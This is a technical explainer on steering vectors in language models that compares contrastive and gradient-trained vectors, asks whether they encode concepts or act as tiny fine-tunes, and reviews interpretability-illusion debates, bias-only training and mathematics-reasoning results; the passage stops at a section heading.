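# Do trained steering vectors encode a model's concepts, or are they very small fine-tunes?

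## Steering vectors and the two ways to make them

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while the model runs, to change what it writes. A vector can make a chat model agree more readily with its user, refuse more requests, or bring every conversation round to weddings. The model's weights don't change. A researcher can either compute the vector from the model's own activations on contrasting texts or train it by gradient descent until the model produces the wanted output. People disagree about whether a trained vector reveals a concept that the model already uses or is a very small fine-tune that happens to work.

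### Adding a vector to the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these parts pass information to each other through a running vector called the residual stream. Each part reads a linear projection of the residual stream and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Its number of dimensions, d, ranges from hundreds in small models to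 tens of thousands in large ones.

Because the stream is a sum, anyone can add a vector to it, and later layers will process that vector along with the rest. The stream also has no privileged axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so a single coordinate need not mean anything. If the stream holds concepts, directions are a natural place to look for them, which is why so much of the evidence concerns the direction of a vector.

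Write h for the residual stream at some layer and token position. Steering makes the replacement

h → h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The model computes everything downstream from the altered h. The experimenter still has to choose a layer and the positions at which to add v, and practice varies a good deal: some add one vector at every position after the user's prompt, some only at the last token, some a separate vector at every layer. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, likened steering vectors to "virtual bias terms", a bias term being a constant that a layer adds whatever its input. The comparison fits any steering vector, however its maker arrived at it. The constant does not have a constant effect, though: Braun (2026), in *Understanding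 Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that the size of the effect varies from one input to the next and that steering is unreliable for many behaviours.

### Computing a vector from contrasting texts

Turner and colleagues made a steering vector from two prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They ran a model on each, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. The model had been continuing "I hate you because" with insults, but when they added the vector to its activations, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

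A single pair gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs, each built from a multiple-choice question. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents. The positive text ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour (here, accepting correction), the negative text with the other letter. If pᵢ and nᵢ are the activations at that letter in the i-th pair, the vector is

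v = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − nᵢ)

Both texts contain the same question, so most of the information in the activations about its topic and wording cancels out. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding this vector once raised the average probability of the correctable answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The method worked less well on sycophancy, where the probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.63 to 0.60 with the vector added and to 0.56 with it subtracted.

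A vector of this kind is a contrastive direction. *Selective Steering* (2026) calls the difference of means the most established way to construct a steering vector. It takes the mean of each set separately, which gives the same direction when the texts come in pairs. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that this method gives the constant shift v that brings negative activations as close as possible to their positive partners, as measured by the average of ‖p − n − v‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives v equal to the average of p − n, which is the formula above. This result concerns distances between activations and does not guarantee that v is the best vector for changing the model's output, although the method did beat the others that Im and Li tested on seven behaviours.

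A person links the vector to a concept by choosing two sets of texts that differ in one respect, and the vector captures that difference as well as the texts do.

### Training a vector on the output

The second recipe starts from the output. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, use a loss that they take from Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan:

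L(v) = −log P(Y | X; v)

Here X is a prompt, Y is the completion the experimenter wants, and P is the probability that the model gives Y when v is present. A language model predicts one token at a time, so the loss is a sum over the tokens of Y, and each term is larger when the model assigns that token a lower probability. Training begins with v at zero or at random values. At each step the experimenter runs the model on X and Y, computes the loss, backpropagates the gradient through the frozen layers to v, and shifts v a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Only the d numbers in v change, so training is quick. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026), which applies this method to speech recognition models, starts v at zero and reports that 500 steps were more than enough.

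No term in this formula represents a concept, and the formula doesn't compare the model's activations on Y with its activations on any other text. Suppose Y consists of insecure code. A vector could make such code more likely by shifting the model towards something like carelessness, or by favouring a few function names that appear in the examples. If both raise the probability of Y equally, the loss is the same.

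A steering vector can also be trained without a target text. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics problems. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, from about 1% to 70%. Training all the weights raised it to 76%.

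### Where trained vectors came from

*Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) credits the first formal use of a learned steering vector to Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They took sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia, and for each one trained a separate vector to make the smallest GPT-2 (d = 768), with its weights frozen, reproduce that sentence exactly. Vectors added at the middle layers nearly always worked, scoring above 99 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap on which 100 is a perfect match. The score fell to 34 at the embedding layer and to 7 just before the output.

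Subramani and colleagues took this to support their hypothesis that the information needed to produce a sentence is already in the model. But it is odd evidence for concepts, because GPT-2 presumably had no ready-made idea of each sentence in a news archive. The model probably supplies most of the knowledge of English, and the vector determines which sentence it produces. Still, Subramani and colleagues report that vectors trained for the same sentence from different random starts ended up close together, so the search was not arbitrary.

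In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) trained steering vectors without specifying a target behaviour. Their method, MELBO, adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and trains it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. If the length is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most of the examples they tried, there was a range in between where the text stayed fluent but changed qualitatively. On one arithmetic prompt, 7 of 32 vectors made a small Qwen model work through the steps before answering, and one of these raised accuracy on other problems of the same form from 11% to 63%. Many vectors had much less effect. When the prompt asked for bomb-making instructions, most of the 32 only reworded the refusal.

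Mack and Turner argue that if a direction has an unusually large effect for its length, later layers must use it. Their experiments support this, since random vectors of the same length typically produced only rephrasings. However, later layers might be sensitive to a direction without using it to represent anything. A related search with no target behaviour, *unsupervised discovery of steering vectors*, also had mixed results, with five of 20 small fine-tunes corresponding to interpretable vectors.

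### Tools for examining a vector

To make a prediction, the model multiplies the final residual stream by the **unembedding matrix**, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Moving the final residual stream in the direction of a token's row therefore raises that token's score.

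The **logit lens** applies the same matrix to the activations of earlier layers. nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and found that the middle layers of GPT-2 yield sensible guesses at the next token. One likely reason is that each layer only adds to the stream, which tends to keep the same directions in use throughout. To read a steering vector this way, one lists the tokens whose rows in the matrix it most resembles. A list of words about caution would be informative, but a list of nonsense is harder to interpret, because nostalgebraist warned that the lens captures only part of what activations contain, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it fails on some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo.

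A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a separate network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary of directions. People can often tell what a feature represents from the texts that activate it, so an SAE offers a way to break a steering vector into named parts. However, Mack and Turner note that an SAE may ignore features that matter only outside its training data.

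*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (**LoRA**), a form of fine-tuning with few trainable parameters. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains an addition to it, BA, the product of a tall thin matrix B and a short wide matrix A. Their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-1 LoRA adjusts 8,192, and a steering vector has 4,096. At rank 1, B is a single column, so the LoRA always pushes along one direction, and the input affects only how far. A rank-1 LoRA is therefore closely related to a steering vector. Recording what a trained LoRA adds to the activations and extracting a single direction from it gives a LoRA-derived vector.

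**Cosine similarity** measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Intuitions about these numbers are unreliable in thousands of dimensions, so it helps to know what cosine to expect by chance. If one vector points along the first axis and the other is a random vector of length 1, their cosine is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore about 1/√d, which is 0.022 for d = 2048 and 0.016 for d = 4096.

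A cosine of 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions is more than six times the chance level of 1/√d, but it is still small. The square of the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, which here is 1%. Two vectors can therefore be clearly related and still be nearly perpendicular. The 1/√d figure assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings and unembeddings were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, and two unrelated vectors within the same 100 dimensions would have a typical cosine of 0.1. It is therefore safer to treat 1/√d as a minimum for the chance level.

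### The concept reading and the fine-tune reading

On the concept reading, a trained vector points along a direction the model uses to represent something. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) give one of the strongest versions of this view in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, though they call it a "fuzzy hypothesis". They propose that the base model already represents the concept or behaviour, that its circuits use this representation for many different tasks, and that gradient descent finds it whether the experimenter trains a LoRA or just a vector.

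The effects of trained vectors spread beyond the behaviour in the training examples, which supports this. Wang and colleagues trained vectors for Gemma 3 12B on examples in which the model always took the risky option or always the safe one. The examples never labelled the options as risky or safe, yet the steered model could identify its attitude to risk when asked. Bozoukov and colleagues obtained the same kind of result with insecure code. After training on code alone, the steered model correctly described its code as insecure 87% of the time, against 85% for a rank-1 LoRA. A vector that only favoured certain function names should not affect how the model answers a question about itself.

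On the fine-tune reading, a trained vector is a set of d adjustable parameters that gradient descent sets to whatever values lower the loss. Its success then shows that the model is easy to adjust, but nothing about the model's concepts. Generalisation by trained vectors fits this view too, because ordinary fine-tunes also generalise. Panickssery and colleagues found that fine-tuning on multiple-choice letters carried over to free-form answers, except for sycophancy.

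A trained steering vector can produce a behavior without encoding the corresponding concept. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a reward for correct mathematics. The vector closed more than half the gap between the base model and full fine-tuning, but its main effect was to make the model likelier to begin its answer with the word "To". Appending "To" to each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. This kind of shortcut is most likely at the last layer, because no later layer remains to process the vector, and it explained less in Llama. But the problem also occurs at other layers. The post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors that all make a model write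 code, and they cannot all point along a single direction for code.

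## What it would take for a vector to encode a concept

The claim that a steering vector encodes a concept, such as caution, can mean at least six different things. Each meaning requires its own evidence, and a vector can pass the tests for some but fail the tests for others.

- (a) Adding the vector produces the behaviour. The evidence is what the steered model writes, compared with what it writes under random vectors of the same length.
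- (b) The model's own activations move along the vector when the concept is present. To check this, a researcher runs the model unsteered on texts with and without the concept and projects the activations onto the vector. A high cosine similarity with a contrastive direction is evidence of the same kind.
- (c) Later layers use the direction in tasks the vector was not trained on. Since fine-tunes carry over to new tasks too, it is better evidence if erasing the direction from an unsteered run damages the model's handling of the concept, or if a researcher can find the attention heads that read it.
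- (d) People can decode it, with the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder. Ideally they can name the concept without knowing what the vector was trained for. If they fail, the tool may be at fault.
- (e) Independent training runs find it again. Here the evidence is the cosine similarity between vectors trained from different random starts and on different examples.
- (f) It works at a size the model's activations normally reach. The comparison is between how far the vector pushes and how far natural activations spread in that direction. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, mention experiments that multiply feature values by as much as 15.

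The concept reading requires that activations move along the vector (b) and that later layers use it (c). The fine-tune reading predicts only that adding the vector works (a), though it is also compatible with a vector that is readable or repeatable.

### From steering to representation

Researchers often go straight from a steering result to a claim about representation. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, gives the usual reason for steering at all. A linear probe, which is a classifier trained on activations, can pick up information that the model never uses. So anyone who wants to conclude that the model uses a direction to represent a concept has to show that the direction affects the output. That is reasonable as a requirement. If it is treated as sufficient, the argument goes like this:

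1. Adding v to the residual stream makes the model produce behaviour B.
2. When the model produces B unaided, its later layers read a representation of the relevant concept from the residual stream.
3. Adding v produces B through that same computation.
4. Therefore v represents the concept.

The experiment measures premise 1. Much of the field assumes premise 2. Premise 3 usually goes unstated, and the steering result does not test it. This is one reason *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot justify the conclusion. The vectors in *Line of Sight* were differences between mean activations, so they at least started from activations the model produces naturally, which a trained vector does not.

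A toy network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, makes the gap easy to see. The network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x). Its output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so y always equals x. The first hidden unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is zero for every input. The third does the work.

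Suppose x = 1 and an experimenter wants the output to be 5. Adding (0, 0, 4) achieves this through the third unit. Adding (0, 2, 0) also achieves it, since h becomes (1, 2, 1) and the output is 4 + 1 = 5. This second vector acts entirely through the second unit, which the network never normally uses.

With the loss (y − 5)², the gradient with respect to v is always a multiple of the output weights, (0, 2, 1). Gradient descent from zero therefore ends at v = (0, 1.6, 0.8). This vector adds 3.2 to the output through the second unit and 0.8 through the third, so four fifths of the effect comes through the silent unit. Each unit's share is proportional to the square of its output weight and does not depend on how active the unit is on real inputs.

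This vector does well on most of the other tests. Natural activations project onto it in exact proportion to x, so it detects x perfectly. Every run that starts from zero produces the same vector. Its size is also normal, because the steered activation has the same projection onto v as the activation for x = 5. But its cosine similarity with the contrastive direction, (4, 0, 4), is only 0.32, and no input produces the steered activation (1, 1.6, 1.8).

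### The dispute over dormant directions

Makelov and colleagues call a direction like the second unit's "dormant" and one like the first unit's "causally disconnected". They were studying subspace activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on two inputs and replaces the activation's component along some direction in one run with its value from the other. Patching can change the output only if the two runs' activations differ along that direction. They differ along (1, 1, 0)/√2 because of the disconnected unit, and patching along it changes the output through the dormant unit. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives h = (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the output changes as if the researcher had found where the network stores x. A steering vector can change the output using the dormant direction alone, since the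 experimenter sets the vector's size instead of taking it from a difference between two runs.

Makelov and colleagues also reported the illusion in GPT-2 Small. In the prompt, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how attention heads pass along which name came first, and had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. They found a direction inside that MLP using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it changes the output as intended. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, measured in logits. When they deleted the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the figure fell to 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference.

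Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same deletion test to the direction (0, 0, 1) in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the obviously faithful one. The component with no effect on the output is (0, −0.4, 0.8), and deleting it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so this direction fails the test too. They think real representations routinely overlap with the null space of later layers, and that the supposed illusions are "simply facts about how networks work".

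Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The patch along the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, on a task that the model gets right 91.6% of the time, and they interpret that as a failure to find anything. A measure based on logits can show a large effect even when no answer changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model has lost about half of its preference for that name but still favors it. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure in advance, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so patching one of them will rarely change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction overfits and may mean no more than "return this answer", an objection that applies equally to steering vectors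 trained on one example.

The reply does show that the deletion test alone cannot discredit a direction. Its objection is stronger for the toy network, where the vectors (0, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 4) differ by (4, −2, 4), which adds nothing to the output. Calling one route natural and the other dormant therefore depends on treating the three hidden units as separate parts. Makelov and colleagues concede that this distinction is artificial in the toy network, but they argue that attention heads and MLP layers in a transformer do recognisably different jobs, and that a good explanation should respect the boundaries between them. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these directions reveal what the layer has learned.

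A nonlinear network gives a clearer case, because each unit is either on or off. Grant and colleagues construct one with four inputs and three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless the sum it receives is positive. The network outputs "A" if any hidden unit is active. Class A consists of the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit receives h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, which is never positive on these four. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B example gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now outputs "A", but only because the third unit has switched on, while the two units that normally produce that output stay at zero. On the second B example, the same vector changes the output to "A" by activating the first unit, which is one of those two.

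This vector is a contrastive direction, so the problem is not limited to trained vectors. A vector can pass both tests (a) and (b) without establishing premise 3, which can hold for some inputs and not others. Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway like this one. They add that the harm depends on the claim. The hidden pathway is not a problem for someone who only wants the model to answer "A".

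### How readily training takes the hidden route

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on every benchmark prompt, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successful interventions depended on them. They then used DAS to train directions on tasks that included choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence about, say, a king. On this task, when the pathways involved individual units leaving their normal range, 81–100% of the trained directions' successes came mostly through the planted route in every model. On subject–verb agreement, where the natural signal is strong, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

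A size check would not have caught these cases. Liu and Chen measured the distance from each successful intervention's altered activation to its nearest natural neighbour, and tested how well that distance identified the successes that relied on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted-pathway success had a larger distance than a randomly chosen genuine one, was between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. The planted-pathway successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did, so working at a normal size (f) is weak evidence that a vector works in the normal way.

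However, Liu and Chen planted these pathways themselves and made them easy to use. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on units outside their natural range. When they barred DAS from the most obvious natural directions in Qwen2.5-7B, though, 49 of its 154 successes on subject–verb agreement did. Their check can also miss unnatural pathways. On planted ones, it detected 80–94% of the cases in which single units left their range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every unit stayed within range and only the combination was unnatural.

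So gradient descent takes a hidden route if a convenient one exists, but obvious ones seem to be rare in these models on short grammatical tasks. This may not hold for steering vectors, because the size of a DAS patch comes from the difference between two real activations, whereas the basic steering loss doesn't limit how large a trained vector can get.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

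*AxBench* (2025) scores methods on detection and steering separately, using synthetic texts. For detection, a method must distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that do not, usually by projecting the model's activations onto the method's vector. For steering, a language model judge gives the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

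| Method | How it obtains the vector | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Subtracts mean activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Trained steering vector | Trains on the model's output | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one vector for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |

The detection scores are close together, but the steering scores differ by a factor of 20. The probe detects concepts about as well as the difference of means but steers less than half as well. The trained vector's detection score of 0.912 is also weak evidence about the model's concepts, because a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words a text contains, reaches 0.914.

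Oddly, the vector trained on the output is the worst at changing it. This may be partly because *AxBench* constrains vectors to length 1 during training, which may give them too little influence on the output for the loss to shape their direction well. Other experiments have trained vectors that steer strongly, so the 0.026 is probably due more to this setup than to trained vectors in general.

ReFT-r1 uses a single vector w both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it. Each token's detection score is the dot product of w with the activation at that token, with negative values set to zero. During training, ReFT-r1 adds w to the activations with a strength equal to the average of the highest scores. The loss rewards the model for predicting texts that express the concept, and a penalty pushes the remaining detection scores towards zero. ReFT-r1 scored 0.543 on steering and 0.938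 on detection, compared with 0.026 and 0.912 for the plain trained vector.

The vector may steer better because it has to match the model's own representation, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, since the strength of the push also changed from a fixed amount to one that depends on the activations. Better steering may not need a detection objective. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) train for promoting and suppressing a concept together, and on Gemma models from 2 to 27 billion parameters their method outperforms all existing methods trained to predict the target text.

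A vector can pass the test of natural activations (b) and still reliably suppress the concept when added. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, computed differences of means at the outputs of individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. Some of these vectors separated texts with and without a concept very well, yet adding them consistently suppressed the concept and subtracting them promoted it. Later heads responded as if the concept were absent. Torop and colleagues used that response to decide which vectors to flip, and this improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

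The same split appears among the features of sparse autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the words one would read off it. The input score measures how well those words match the texts that activate the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on what the model writes. Features with high output scores steer well, while those with high input scores are relatively ineffective, even when they look relevant to the concept.

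A low steering score for a contrastive direction does not show that the model lacks the concept, either. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a concept may be present in the residual stream in a nonlinear form, in which case the difference of means does not line up with the output and adding it does not steer the model.

### What training on the output does not rule out

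The lack of a term for concepts in the loss doesn't show that a vector trained by gradient descent encodes none. Whether the trained vector uses the natural route depends on the network. In the toy network, setting the second unit's output weight to zero makes the same training procedure end at (0, 0, 4), which works only through the unit that carries x.

Makelov and colleagues report a real case, another direction trained with DAS for the same task and at the same layer of GPT-2 Small, but in the residual stream instead of inside the MLP. Patching along it flipped the model's answer 74.8% of the time. Deleting the part that the relevant later heads cannot read reduced the effect on the logits only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Any effect above 100% reverses the model's average preference. The trained direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention is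 most sensitive, compared with about 0.04 expected by chance in 768 dimensions.

The cosine is the least persuasive of these numbers, because training on the output tends to find directions the output is sensitive to. The toy vector (0, 1.6, 0.8) lies exactly along such a direction, yet it works mostly through a silent unit. The stronger evidence is that natural activations separate clearly along the trained direction by which name came first, and that the earlier heads known to carry this information write to that direction. Wu and colleagues, who dispute much else, obtained similar results. Their trained direction changed the answer as intended about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

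Makelov and colleagues suggest that the location explains the difference. Everything the model computes at a token position passes through the residual stream, so the signal from earlier components can't bypass a patch there, as it can bypass a patch in an MLP. Most steering vectors also act on the residual stream, which counts in favour of their encoding concepts. But DAS has to find a direction along which real activations differ, because patching would otherwise do nothing, and the ordinary steering loss doesn't require this.

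An extra term in the loss can supply something similar. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised DAS for pushing later MLP activations outside their natural range. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways involved individual units leaving their range, the penalty cut the share of successes that came mostly through those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so gradient descent could have found the natural mechanism even without the penalty. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the genuine directions, the penalty no longer helped much, and at least 92% of the remaining successes came through the planted pathways.

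## A trained vector as a bias term

On the fine-tune reading, a trained vector is a small set of learned parameters. This is literally true for the most common way of steering, because adding v to the residual stream at the end of a layer, at every token, gives exactly the same model as adding v to a bias term in that layer.

### Folding the vector into the weights

Let x be the residual stream entering a layer at one token position. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues write the layer as two steps, attention and then the MLP:

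y = x + Attention(LN(x))

z = y + MLP(LN(y))

LN stands for layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size before each part reads it. (Attention also reads the other token positions, which this notation leaves out.) The MLP is

MLP(u) = f(uW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here f is a nonlinear function, W₂ is the output projection, and b₁ and b₂ are bias terms. Writing out the MLP in the second step and adding v gives

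z + v = y + f(LN(y)W₁ + b₁)W₂ + (b₂ + v)

The right-hand side is the original layer with b₂ + v in place of b₂. Both b₂ and v are the same for every token and every input, so the steered model and the edited model always produce the same output. An experimenter could save the edited weights and delete the steering code. Many current models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, use a variant of the MLP that *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) writes without bias terms. In that variant b₂ is zero, so v is the layer's only bias.

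The equivalence shows that training a steering vector is a form of fine-tuning in which only b₂ changes. It holds for contrastive directions too, so it doesn't by itself favour the fine-tune reading. It also leaves open whether gradient descent sets b₂ to a direction that the model uses for a concept.

The equivalence holds only if v is added at every token. If an experimenter adds v only after the prompt, no fixed b₂ can reproduce the effect, because changing b₂ would also shift the activations at the prompt's tokens, which affect later tokens through attention. The equivalence also fails when the steering strength depends on the input, as it does in ReFT-r1. A vector added between attention and the MLP corresponds instead to the bias of attention's output projection, and the same layer's MLP then processes it.

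### Training only the biases

A year before Subramani and colleagues trained steering vectors on GPT-2, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) fine-tuned BERT, an earlier transformer language model, by training only its bias terms and a small classifier for each task. Their paper, *BitFit*, reports that biases make up 0.09% of the smaller BERT model's parameters. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, this model averaged 82.4 when they trained the biases and classifier, 82.3 when they trained all the weights, and 62.1 when they trained only the classifier. Training the same number of parameters, picked at random from the whole model, gave 78.5, so biases are an unusually effective place to intervene.

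BitFit trains several biases in each layer, and one of them is already a steering vector, because BERT adds it to the layer's final output. But the biases that changed most during training were inside the layer, in the MLP's first matrix (b₁ above) and in the queries, which are compared with keys to determine how much each token draws on each other token. The key biases did not change at all. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of the query qᵢ and the key kⱼ. Adding a constant vector c to every key adds the same amount, qᵢ·c, to all of token i's scores, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Adding c to every query instead adds c·kⱼ, which varies with j, so it changes where the model attends.

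A steering vector v changes these inner biases indirectly. When a later layer applies a matrix W and a bias b to the shifted stream x + v, it computes W(x + v) + b = Wx + (b + Wv). Apart from the rescaling by layer normalization, v therefore shifts the query and inner MLP biases of later layers. BitFit can set each of those biases separately, whereas one steering vector shifts them all together.

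### Pushes that depend on the input

A rank-1 LoRA on the output projection adds B(A·x), where x is now the input to W₂ and A·x is a single number. If that number is 2 at one token, 0 at the next and −1 at a third, the LoRA adds 2B, then nothing, then −B. A steering vector adds v at all three tokens. The two match only if A·x is the same at every token.

The best constant substitute for this LoRA, measured by average squared distance, is B times the average of A·x. It loses the variation in A·x, which leaves an error of ‖B‖² times the variance of A·x. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to LoRAs spread over many layers. They multiply the whole weight update by a strength s, calculate how fast a layer's activations change as s rises from zero, and average that rate of change over a set of prompts to get a steering vector.

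The conversion has two sources of error, which are that activations do not move in a straight line as s grows and that their rate of change differs between prompts. Kunda and colleagues prove that the mean squared error from the second source is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs in the sample and Q is an upper bound on how quickly the rate varies with the input. If a fine-tune shifts activations identically for every input, Q is zero and averaging adds no error. In their experiments, the resulting vectors controlled behaviour more accurately than existing steering methods.

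Adila and colleagues compare small weight changes with small activation changes inside an MLP. If W is one of the matrices applied to the MLP's input h, changing W by ΔW adds ΔW·h to W·h, and shifting h by Δh adds W·Δh. Both additions then go through the same later steps. A change to the output projection has a counterpart in steering after the MLP, but not before it. To match a weight change, the shift must vary with h, because ΔW·h does, so a fixed vector can match it only on average.

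### Mathematics with one vector per layer

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii and colleagues asked how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning they could get by training just one vector per layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so its vectors have 131,072 parameters in total, about 0.0016% of the model. They compared the vectors with full fine-tuning and with rank-4 LoRAs on the MLP's output projection. In Llama-3.1-8B, where that projection has 14,336 inputs, these LoRAs have about 2.4 million parameters, 18 times as many as the vectors.

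For each problem, the model writes a batch of answers. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains the correct result inside a box, and 0 otherwise. The training method subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward, then makes answers with a positive remainder more likely and the others less likely. Sinii and colleagues trained this way on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and tested on 500 problems from each, averaging over eight sampled answers. The table gives percent accuracy for training and testing on the same dataset.

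| Model | Test | Base | All weights | Vectors | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
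| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 |

The vectors achieved about 80% of full fine-tuning's gain in the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, and exceeded it for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH. When Sinii and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, the vectors beat full fine-tuning in three of the four models, with 48.7% against 40.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. They attribute this to regularization, because training has less room to overfit when it adjusts so few numbers. They tried only a narrow range of training settings, so a difference of a point or two in this table means little.

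The scores near zero are probably due largely to format. A correct answer outside a box gets no credit, and a model without instruction tuning may rarely box its answers. Llama's jump on GSM8K therefore overstates how much the vectors improved its arithmetic.

### One layer at a time

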